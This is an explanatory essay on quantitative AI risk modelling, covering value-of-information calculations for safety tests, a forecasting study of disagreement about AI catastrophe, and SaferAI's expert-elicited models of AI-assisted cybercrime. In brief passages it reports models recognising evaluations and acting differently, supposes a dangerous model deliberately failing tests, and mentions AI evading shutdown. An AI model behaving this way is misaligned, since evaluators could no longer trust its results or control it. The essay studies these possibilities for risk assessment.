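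A tester makes one attempt to bypass the safeguards, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the Beta(2, 8) distribution becomes Beta(3, 8), with a mean of 0.273. The expected loss rises to $1.273 million, and buying the protection saves $73,000. The test is therefore worth 0.2 × $73,000, or about $15,000. Ten attempts are worth about $61,000, and knowing the exact probability of a bypass is worth $109,000. A second attempt adds less than $2,000, because one bypass in two attempts would not justify the purchase, but a third adds about $15,000. The owner should therefore compare the total value of each possible number of attempts with its total cost.

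If the purchase costs $1.5 million, one or two tests are worth nothing, because the expected loss would stay below that price even if every test ended in a bypass. Three tests are worth about $3,500, because three bypasses in a row would justify the purchase. Someone who judges tests one at a time could wrongly conclude that testing is useless.

This example is easy because updating a Beta distribution only requires counting. In most models the analyst has to simulate possible data sets and update the whole model for each one. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) reports that the computation this takes long restricted the method to simple models and study designs. The paper compares four faster approximations, all of which start from the draws of an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. These approximations require skill in regression or Bayesian modelling, and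 that requirement may be a greater obstacle in AI risk than computing time.

### Which questions would change minds about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute used a related measure to study a disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record, and the concerned participants worked on AI safety or related research. The median sceptic initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

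The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts. From about 250 ideas, the organisers selected 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts of about an hour. Each participant estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given a "yes", and the organisers inferred the probability given a "no". The score of a question is

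P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, forecast now)

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). This is how much the participant expects the answer to improve their forecast under a logarithmic scoring rule. Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the score of a perfect question, one that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, if someone's forecast is 20%, and a question with a 35% chance of a "yes" would move it to 28% or 15.7%, the question achieves only 2.1% of the maximum.

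The table gives the median share of the maximum for some of the leading questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
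| Superforecasters become much more worried | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. Faster US economic growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release both scored zero for the median member of each group. The best question for each individual scored higher, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics.

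The question about replication and shutdown narrowed the gap between the two sides the most, but only by about 5%, and even this figure is fragile. In one typical pair, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these outcomes by a compromise between the sceptic's 15% probability of a "yes" and the concerned participant's 31.5%. If the concerned participant's probability is used instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a person with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to lower their own forecast on average. The predicted convergence therefore depends on the sceptic being nearer the truth about the evaluation.

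The rankings are also uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants and found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. The conditional forecasts could also change a lot with more thought. When concerned participants were asked to imagine two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030, their median probability of existential catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes and 17% when they were asked to spend an hour. A critic praises the study's list of questions in *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* but finds it no help in updating a model of the world.

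The score measures how much a question would change beliefs, which is different from how much it would improve a decision. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. For that person, a question that moved the forecast from 1% to 25% would score very highly but have no value for policy. A regulator whose threshold for action is 1% might benefit greatly from a question that moved its estimate from 0.9% to 1.1%, although that question would score close to zero.

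### Choosing tests for AI systems

Murray and colleagues expect risk models to guide AI evaluators by identifying where uncertainty is largest and where more tests would have the greatest impact. These places can differ. To find where tests would have the greatest impact, someone must specify what they would do after each possible result.

Companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when they make important decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The EU also has a legal reason to weigh what a test reveals against its cost, because its rules must be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which code contains the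 flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench and CyberGym are more realistic and more expensive. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving on only if its result leaves doubt.

A value-of-information calculation can show when a test is worth running. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous model costs $40 million, and holding back any model costs $10 million. Without a test, the developer releases the model at an expected cost of $8 million. Now suppose there is a cheap test at which a dangerous model always succeeds and a safe one succeeds half the time. Success raises the chance of danger to one in three, so the developer holds the model back after a success and releases it after a failure, which makes the test worth $2 million. A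 perfect test is worth $6 million. Running the cheap test first and the perfect one only after a success is also worth $6 million, but requires the perfect test only 60% of the time. This sequence costs less than always running the perfect test if the cheap test costs less than 40% as much as the perfect one.

The result depends on how dangerous models behave in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise evaluations and act differently in them. If a dangerous model deliberately failed the cheap test half the time, safe and dangerous models would be equally likely to pass, and the test alone would be worthless. The two-stage scheme would be worth only $3 million, because half of the dangerous models would never reach the second test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that capability tests do not measure risk directly and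 that their results are hard to compare across models and over time. An evaluator would have to estimate these weaknesses before calculating what a test is worth.

Mougan and colleagues doubt that any single metric can capture how informative a test is, and they say that weighing a test's informativeness against its burden is an open challenge. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is a single metric, but calculating it requires a stated decision, a loss for each mistake and the probability of each test result, and regulators may disagree about all of these.

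None of these works reports that a calculated value of information determined which AI test someone built. The Forecasting Research Institute's study comes close, since its best question for narrowing the disagreement was about an evaluation. However, METR, the organisation named in the question, was already working on such evaluations. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that also comes close. It drew on more than 12,000 incidents of AI-assisted cyberattack to identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for them. This is a sensible way to find steps worth testing, but it ranks them by the resources an attacker needs and doesn't account for what a defender or regulator would do differently after seeing the results.

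## An application: nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published nine network-structured models of cybercrime. They combine many of the methods covered so far, including Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo simulation, Shapley values and Borgonovo's delta. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) had earlier linked one benchmark to one risk factor. The nine models cover the path from a benchmark score to a yearly loss in dollars.

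### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. They kept nine, favouring scenarios that were realistic, had happened before and seemed likely to change with AI. All nine models have the same form:

yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor × success probability × damage per success

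This is the three-factor model with attempts split in two, because AI could attract new criminals, speed up existing ones, or both.

The success probability is itself the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. Murray and colleagues ask about each step only on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, because a failed step ends the attack.

This keeps the number of estimates small but limits what the network can compute. In the safeguard example, an investigator can work back from harm to the probability of a bypass, because the network includes the probability of harm when the safeguards hold. The cybercrime networks have no such entries, so they give the total probability of success but not the probability of one step given the outcome of another.

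### A baseline without AI

To measure uplift, the analyst first needs to estimate the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues publish this baseline in full for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses by organised groups of about ten people. They estimate that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with rented ransomware. Multiplying this by the shares that match the scenario's group size, targets and methods gives about 10 groups, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40.

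The range comes from setting three of the shares low together, then high together. Like Paté-Cornell's "plausible upper bounds", this combines several unlikely values, so the range is probably too wide to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Murray and colleagues chose an estimate of 200 attempts per group a year, after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The 350 came from dividing about 35 successful attacks a year by a success probability of about 10%. If the true probability were half as large, this calculation would give twice as many attempts. Errors in the number of attempts and the success probability therefore partly cancel, and a simulation that draws the two independently will exaggerate the uncertainty in the number of successful attacks.

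The remaining baseline figures are a success probability of 6.4% and damage of about $0.8 million per attack, so the point estimate is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scale up the ransom payments in this scenario to the whole industry and get about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reassuringly of the same order of magnitude, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage. The rest is the victims' recovery costs, and the figure for these may be too high because it comes from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack.

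### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

The evidence about AI capability comes from two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Each benchmark has a node in the network, and the node's state is the hardest task an AI system can solve. Each risk factor has a separate distribution for each state, so an analyst can enter a new system's score and recalculate the risk without consulting the experts again.

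Murray and colleagues report results for two settings. The "state of the art" setting represents the best scores they knew of in October 2025, and the "saturated" setting represents a system that can solve the hardest tasks they selected.

Translating a score into a state requires ranking the tasks by difficulty, and the ranking does not fit the data well. The best system on BountyBench had solved only the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of the 47 tasks. Those five ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the study treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

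The benchmarks also fit some factors better than others. Neither tests social engineering, and Murray and colleagues concede that neither is ideal for estimating how often victims pay. They use Cybench for that factor because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption.

### Asking nine experts

The human estimates cover only the scenario of ransomware against small businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

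1. Each expert studies the material and makes estimates alone, with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the estimates, here in an online workshop led by superforecasters.
3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates in private and need not agree with the others.
4. The analysts combine the second set.

For each estimate, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. The protocol lets them choose their own confidence level because this seems to reduce overconfidence.

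The scenario has ten factors that AI might change, of which six are probabilities and four are quantities. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, an expert has to make 50 estimates per round. To limit the work, the study leaves out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. The process still takes up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

In the discussion, some experts expected AI to bring in new groups by reducing the skill needed. Others thought the main barrier was not technical, since a newcomer also needs criminal contacts and a reputation that makes threats credible. Many found it hard to infer from a coding benchmark whether a victim would pay.

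### Evidence on the experts' calibration

Well-calibrated experts give 90% ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. Nobody can check this directly here, because the questions concern hypothetical AI systems. Murray and colleagues instead test whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The rank correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts apparently adjusted their confidence to the disagreement and others hardly did. The test measures coherence rather than accuracy because, as Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group could be far from the truth.

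Some individual answers also give reason for caution. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

An experiment in the methodology paper tested whether expert review catches errors in the baseline figures. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, wrote false reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. They had changed one estimate from 50% to 85%, which the reviewer called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. This shows that a forewarned expert can notice large errors, but it is weak evidence that experts would correct smaller ones. The false 85% may also have influenced the reviewer's suggestion of 60%.

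### Fitting a distribution to an expert's answers

A simulation needs a distribution for each factor, and the experts supply only a best guess and a range. Because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, or peak, of the distribution. They fit a Beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity. A PERT distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to cover the values from a to b. If its mode is m, its mean is

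mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

A computer searches for the a and b that best reproduce the expert's range, with a above zero.

For example, the baseline number of groups has a mode of 10, and its 5th and 95th percentiles should be 1 and 40. Setting a close to 0 and b to about 69 puts the 95th percentile at 40. But the 5th percentile is then about 2.9, and no other choice of a and b lowers it without allowing a negative number of groups. The fitted distribution therefore understates the probability that only one or two groups are active.

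The mean of the fitted distribution is (0 + 40 + 69)/6, or about 18 groups, nearly twice the most likely value. Using 18 groups instead of 10 would raise the baseline loss from $102 million to about $185 million a year.

A Beta distribution also cannot always match a baseline and both ends of its range. One step has a baseline of 50% and a range of 20% to 90%. A Beta distribution that peaks at 50% is symmetric, so if its 5th percentile is 20%, its 95th percentile has to be 80% rather than 90%.

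The PERT distribution also has a strict maximum, here 69 groups. A strict maximum matters more for damage, because Murray and colleagues expect rare, catastrophic losses to contribute much of the average. They recommend modelling such losses separately instead of relying on experts to allow for them.

### Why each draw uses one expert

To combine the experts' estimates, Murray and colleagues choose one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculate the loss, and repeat.

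Mixing different people's answers would lower the mean, as it did in Froolow's survey. Suppose one expert thinks that AI changes nothing, and another thinks that it doubles the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage. Their overall multipliers are 1 and 8, which average 4.5, but drawing each factor from a randomly chosen expert would give a mean of 1.5³, or about 3.4. Drawing all the factors from one expert also keeps the steps of an attack consistent, since the expert estimated each probability assuming that the earlier steps went as they imagined.

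The resulting distribution is an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions, which preserves their disagreement. If one expert expects damage of $1 million and another $3 million, each with a standard deviation of $0.2 million, the mixture has a standard deviation of about $1 million. Averaging independent draws from the two experts would reduce the standard deviation to $0.14 million and understate the group's uncertainty.

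However, one extreme expert can determine the mean of a mixture. If eight experts expect the risk to double and the ninth expects it to rise fiftyfold, the mean increase is more than sevenfold. This may have happened in this study, since the mean of the human estimates was above the middle half of the distribution.

The simulation still treats the factors as independent within one expert's answers, so it leaves out any uncertainty about AI capability that the factors share. This probably makes the range for the total loss too narrow. In the online discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, risk modellers who make the same assumption say they avoid copulas because of the extra burden on experts.

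### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the scenarios that the human experts did not cover. They gave the model five prompts, each describing a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. The model analysed a benchmark task, proposed a range, criticised its own answer and then gave a final estimate. A second round, in which the simulated experts saw each other's estimates, made little difference, so the study used one round. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

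The methodology paper reports several tests of earlier versions. The model's estimates tracked the difficulty of Cybench tasks and changed sensibly when Murray and colleagues altered the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. They were also close to the estimates of one of two groups of human experts. When the model estimated the same factor from Cybench and from BountyBench, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These tests are evidence that the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

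In the small-business scenario, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound, so if the estimates for the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the damage were each 54% lower, the total would be about a tenth as large. The human experts' estimates of total uplift were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

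It is unclear which estimates are better. The model's written reasons put more weight on the difference between competition problems and real attacks, which is a sensible objection. But the prompts may also lower its estimates. According to the methodology paper, they include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past and a statement that an AI system's mistakes make failure more likely. One of the five profiles is explicitly conservative about what attackers can do.

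The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did, perhaps because giving one language model five descriptions does not produce five independent opinions. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they were told in the prompt that the AI system could solve both. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them give consistent answers.

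In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) are cautiously optimistic about using language models in place of expert panels. They argue that the models have shown some calibration on forecasting questions, can combine technical sources and can give reasons that others can inspect. If these abilities carry over to risk estimation, assessments would become much cheaper. Fritz also worked on the cybercrime study, so the endorsement is not independent.

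### Estimated changes in risk

The table gives the direction in which mean risk changes with the AI systems of October 2025, compared with no AI. All its estimates come from the simulated experts.

| Attackers | Scenario | Change in mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Invoice fraud by email | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| Small groups | Data theft and extortion | Increase |
| Small groups | Theft and sale of login details | Increase |
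| Organised groups | Disruption of online services | Increase |
| Organised groups | Ransomware, small businesses | Increase |
| Organised groups | Ransomware, large businesses | Decrease |
| Leading cyber institutions | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Increase |
| Leading cyber institutions | Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Increase |
| Top state units | Espionage | Decrease |

With AI that saturates the benchmarks, the estimated risks are higher still. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the attackers' skill and the uplift from AI. They modelled small and large targets separately to see whether AI would help criminals move on to larger ones. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

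The uncertainty is large. For ransomware against small businesses, the simulated experts' distribution for the yearly loss runs from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th with 2025 systems. At saturation, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. These losses are long-run averages, as in the three-factor model.

Multiplying the most likely values would hide much of this uncertainty. With 2025 systems, the most likely values for the individual steps in this scenario multiply to about 11%. In the simulation, the most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.4% to 15%. The simulated value is lower because a step's probability can easily be lower than its most likely value, and a few such steps are enough to make the whole attack improbable.

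Murray and colleagues report that the spread grows with AI capability in almost all the models. This is partly an effect of measuring losses in dollars. If every possible loss doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, although the estimate is no less certain in relative terms. In the small-business scenario, the gap between the two percentiles grows from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio between them falls from about 200 to 96. The human estimates are better evidence of growing uncertainty, because their distributions have longer tails at higher capability even after rescaling to the same width. The simulated estimates show no clear pattern.

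### Why some risks appeared to fall

It is surprising that AI would reduce the risk in two scenarios, since criminals can choose not to use it. The simulated experts' reasons included the friction of working with unreliable tools, although they acknowledged that top state units could limit this friction. The prompts in the methodology paper also mention it, so the experts' answers may partly reflect the prompts.

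Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause. Some baseline ranges are wide, with a long tail of high values. The simulated experts saw these ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges for the same factor with AI, which lowers the mean.

This effect can be large. The baseline distribution for the number of ransomware groups has a mode of 10 and a mean of 18. Suppose a simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely number to 12, and gives a symmetric range around it. The mean then falls by a third, from 18 to 12, even though the expert raised the most likely number by 20%. If the same happened to three factors, the estimated risk would fall by about 70%.

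The same effect could reduce the uplift in the seven scenarios where the risk increased. An analyst could avoid it by asking how many times higher each factor would be with AI and multiplying the baseline distribution by the answer. The long tail would then appear in both settings.

### What drives the uplift and the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues divide the uplift among the four factors using logarithmic Shapley values, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If actors and success probability both double while damage halves and attempts stay the same, the shares are 33%, 33%, −33% and 0%, in that order.

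No factor dominates across the nine models. The same factor can account for most of the change in one model and very little, or even a decrease, in another. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts mention detection risk and lack of infrastructure as limits on the number of attacks. The negative shares come partly from the narrowed ranges, so they are poor evidence that AI makes criminals less effective in any way.

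The shares are calculated by multiplying the factors' mean gains, so they also leave out the correlation between factors that the simulation preserves by drawing from one expert at a time. In the earlier example of two experts, this calculation attributes a 3.4-fold increase, whereas the simulated mean rises 4.5-fold. Murray and colleagues could attribute the uplift separately for each expert and compare the results, which would also show whether the experts agree about the cause.

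All four factors contribute to a similar degree to the uncertainty in the total loss, as measured by Borgonovo's delta. An evaluator might conclude that research on any of them would be equally useful.

But the sampling method may contribute to this result. Learning the value of one factor also tells us something about which expert the draw came from, and therefore about the other three factors. Suppose two experts disagree so much that their ranges do not overlap for any factor or for the total. Learning any factor then identifies the expert, so every factor has a delta of at least 0.5, even one with little effect on the loss. Treating the choice of expert as a separate input would distinguish disagreement between experts from the uncertainty each one reports. If disagreement dominates, finding out why the experts disagree could be more useful than studying any single factor.

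### Using the results

Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions and describe the results as a starting point for criticism. They think the models can still help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to address first. Those answers also need care, because an artefact of elicitation can reverse the direction of a change, as the estimated decreases show. A ranking of scenarios is more credible if it holds for both human and simulated estimates, but so far the human estimates cover only one scenario.

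Comparing predictions with events would provide stronger evidence. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks, and looking for changes in security companies' records. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI saturates BountyBench. However, attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at the same time, so only a large effect would stand out from the other changes. For example, one industry estimate is that total ransom payments fell by 36% in 2024.

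The results also reflect the AI systems of 2025. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the tasks its developer ran in autumn 2025. For BountyBench, the study used a leaderboard that lacked newer systems, so it probably underestimated AI capability even at the time. By late 2026, the "saturated" setting may describe the best systems more accurately than the "state of the art" setting does.

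If so, a decision-maker should start from the higher estimates, but the models can't show how much further the risk rises as AI improves. A system that has just solved the hardest selected tasks and a far more capable one would put the benchmark nodes in the same state. To tell them apart, analysts would need harder benchmarks and a new round of estimates. Jackson and colleagues, who include several members of the SaferAI team, therefore argue that AI risk modelling needs institutions that can maintain and update the models.

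## When the network itself may be wrong

A risk model can have accurate parameters and still give a badly wrong answer. In the earlier cooling-pump example, decades of records might establish each pump's failure rate almost exactly. An analyst who joined the two pumps with an AND gate and left out the flood would be almost certain that both fail in one year out of 10,000, when the true figure is about 81 in 10,000. More data on each pump separately would not reveal the error.

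Attribution would not reveal it either, because Sobol indices and Shapley effects would divide the small remaining uncertainty between the two pumps and assign none to the flood.

### Missing pathways

The pump model lacks a link between two events that it contains. A model can also lack a whole route to harm. Suppose the safeguard example has no node for theft of the AI system, which would let the thieves run it without any safeguards. If theft has a probability of 0.1 and leads to harm half the time, the probability of harm is

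0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 14%

The two-node network gives 10% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so 14% is within one standard deviation. Collecting a hundred times as much evidence from tests of the safeguards would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, because the standard deviation would fall to 0.6 points and 14% would be more than six standard deviations away.

Tests of a system's safeguards do not cover theft of the system, but records of real incidents would include harm from stolen systems. An analyst who counted these incidents among the cases where the safeguards held would raise the estimate of c. Whole-system records can therefore partly make up for a missing pathway in a way that estimates of separate steps cannot. AI risk models rely mostly on estimates of separate steps because there are few incidents to count.

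Even experts who understand a system well can miss a pathway. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They knew the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

For advanced AI, analysts may not be able to list the possible disasters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis. In *Dark Speculation*, they propose that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each one. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For a 2024 government data request, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads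 radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague worry can look less likely once someone writes out what would have to happen.

Repeating the exercise would shrink the set of unimagined disasters but could not measure what is left. If new scenarios keep adding a lot to the total risk, the list is incomplete. If they add little, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

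### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 faced these problems on a large scale. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had met a harsher reception. Critics attacked its incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group of seven, led by H. W. Lewis, to review it.

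Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed poor data, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and questionable statistics, including inconsistent propagation of uncertainty. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

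Some of the errors that Lewis and colleagues found made the risk look too high. The study often used regulators' cautious assumptions, and it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant. The group could not judge whether these errors outweighed those that made the risk look too low.

Lewis and colleagues argued that analysts cannot list every accident sequence and can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that the ones they left out add little risk. In the three years after the study, nobody had found a new sequence that would double the estimated risk, and some members of the group inferred that the missing sequences multiplied the risk by a small factor at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could support such confidence for a system as complex as a reactor. The operating record was too short to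 settle the question. After several hundred reactor-years, it was still consistent with a core-melt rate tens of times the study's figure.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable, but it still concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It also concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the mean risk by a factor of 12. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the NRC as responding to Lewis and colleagues that it no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable.

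Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the study's finding that small leaks, operating disturbances and human error were important contributors to risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 involved all three, so the study's ranking of risks was useful even though its estimate of total risk was not reliable.

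Analysts of AI risk now face the same question about coverage. Jackson and colleagues report from their 2026 workshop that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can help to compare interventions or find the dominant pathways, but they are less suitable for showing that a risk is below a threshold. As the experience with reactors suggests, a partial sum is a lower bound only if the scenarios in it are not overestimated. The nine cybercrime models cover few of the 560 possible combinations, but their total for those few could still be too high if the survey of recovery costs has inflated their damage figures, as it might have.

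### When a mistake is likelier than the disaster

For very rare disasters, the chance of a mistake in the analysis can be much larger than the risk it estimates. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that a report supplies only the probability of X given A, whereas a decision-maker needs

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

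In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance that both occur is one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments have more places for errors. A 1999 analysis of a particle collider put the risk that it would create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake,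 the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may apply a good theory badly, as with Castle Bravo. The calculation may be wrong, as when a mix-up between metric and imperial units destroyed a Mars probe in 1999. They prefer this division to the usual one between model and parameter uncertainty, which doesn't cover mistakes that nobody has noticed.

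Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. But an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher.

The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Most mistakes do not make a disaster likely, and if this probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust the report's figure, but it replaces that figure with the product of two guesses.

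The possibility that the network is wrong matters more when the estimated probability is small. In the safeguard example, if there is a 5% chance that the network is badly wrong, and the probability of harm in that case is 30%, the overall probability rises only from 10% to 11%. The five-step attack has an estimated 0.00032 chance of success. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker has a shortcut that works one time in ten, the overall probability rises to about 0.0053, nearly 17 times the original estimate. The five steps account for only 6% of that total, so an evaluator should look for shortcuts before refining the estimates for the steps.

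### Feedback and the order of events

Many risks involve feedback loops, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Successful ransomware attacks, for example, bring in money that pays for more attacks. Suppose there would be 100 attempts a year without this money, and each success leads to 20 extra attempts the following year. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts per year settles at 100/(1 − 20p), provided p is below 0.05.

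| Success probability | Successes per year without feedback | Successes per year with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.05 or more | 5 or more | grows every year |

At the median success probability of 0.01, the feedback hardly matters. But in the three-factor model the success probability has a 5% chance of being above 0.05, and attacks would then multiply until something outside the model stopped them. Leaving out this feedback makes the high end of the loss distribution far too low. Feedback can also reduce risk, since defenders respond to successful attacks, and a model without that response would overstate the losses.

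The analyst can remove the loop by giving each year its own copy of the nodes, with arrows pointing only from one year to the next. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and more uncertainty. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate attackers and defenders individually, or keep a static model and replace it often. Workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up with new risks.

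Timing matters even without feedback. Carlsmith's chain of steps to an AI catastrophe, from which Froolow derived the 1.6% estimate, has no dates. In a sequel, Froolow added dates. In each simulated future, an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe and a solution to AI alignment (a way of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) each arrive at some date or not at all, and the earliest decides the outcome. Froolow drew the dates from the same kind of survey answers as before but kept each step's probability at its mean, so that only the change in structure could affect the result.

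The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so a model that fixes both dates at their medians always has the solution arriving too late. Treating the two events as a race takes into account the roughly one-fifth of answers that put the solution first.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. Froolow treated alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, and acknowledged that this is probably unrealistic. Part of the reduction came from other disasters, such as nuclear war, happening before an AI catastrophe could. Respondents who expected a timely solution may also have already given lower probabilities for the steps, in which case modelling the race counts their optimism twice. The result is still good evidence that an unstated assumption,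 the fixed order of events, can affect an estimate as much as many disputes about parameters do.

### Long chains of required steps

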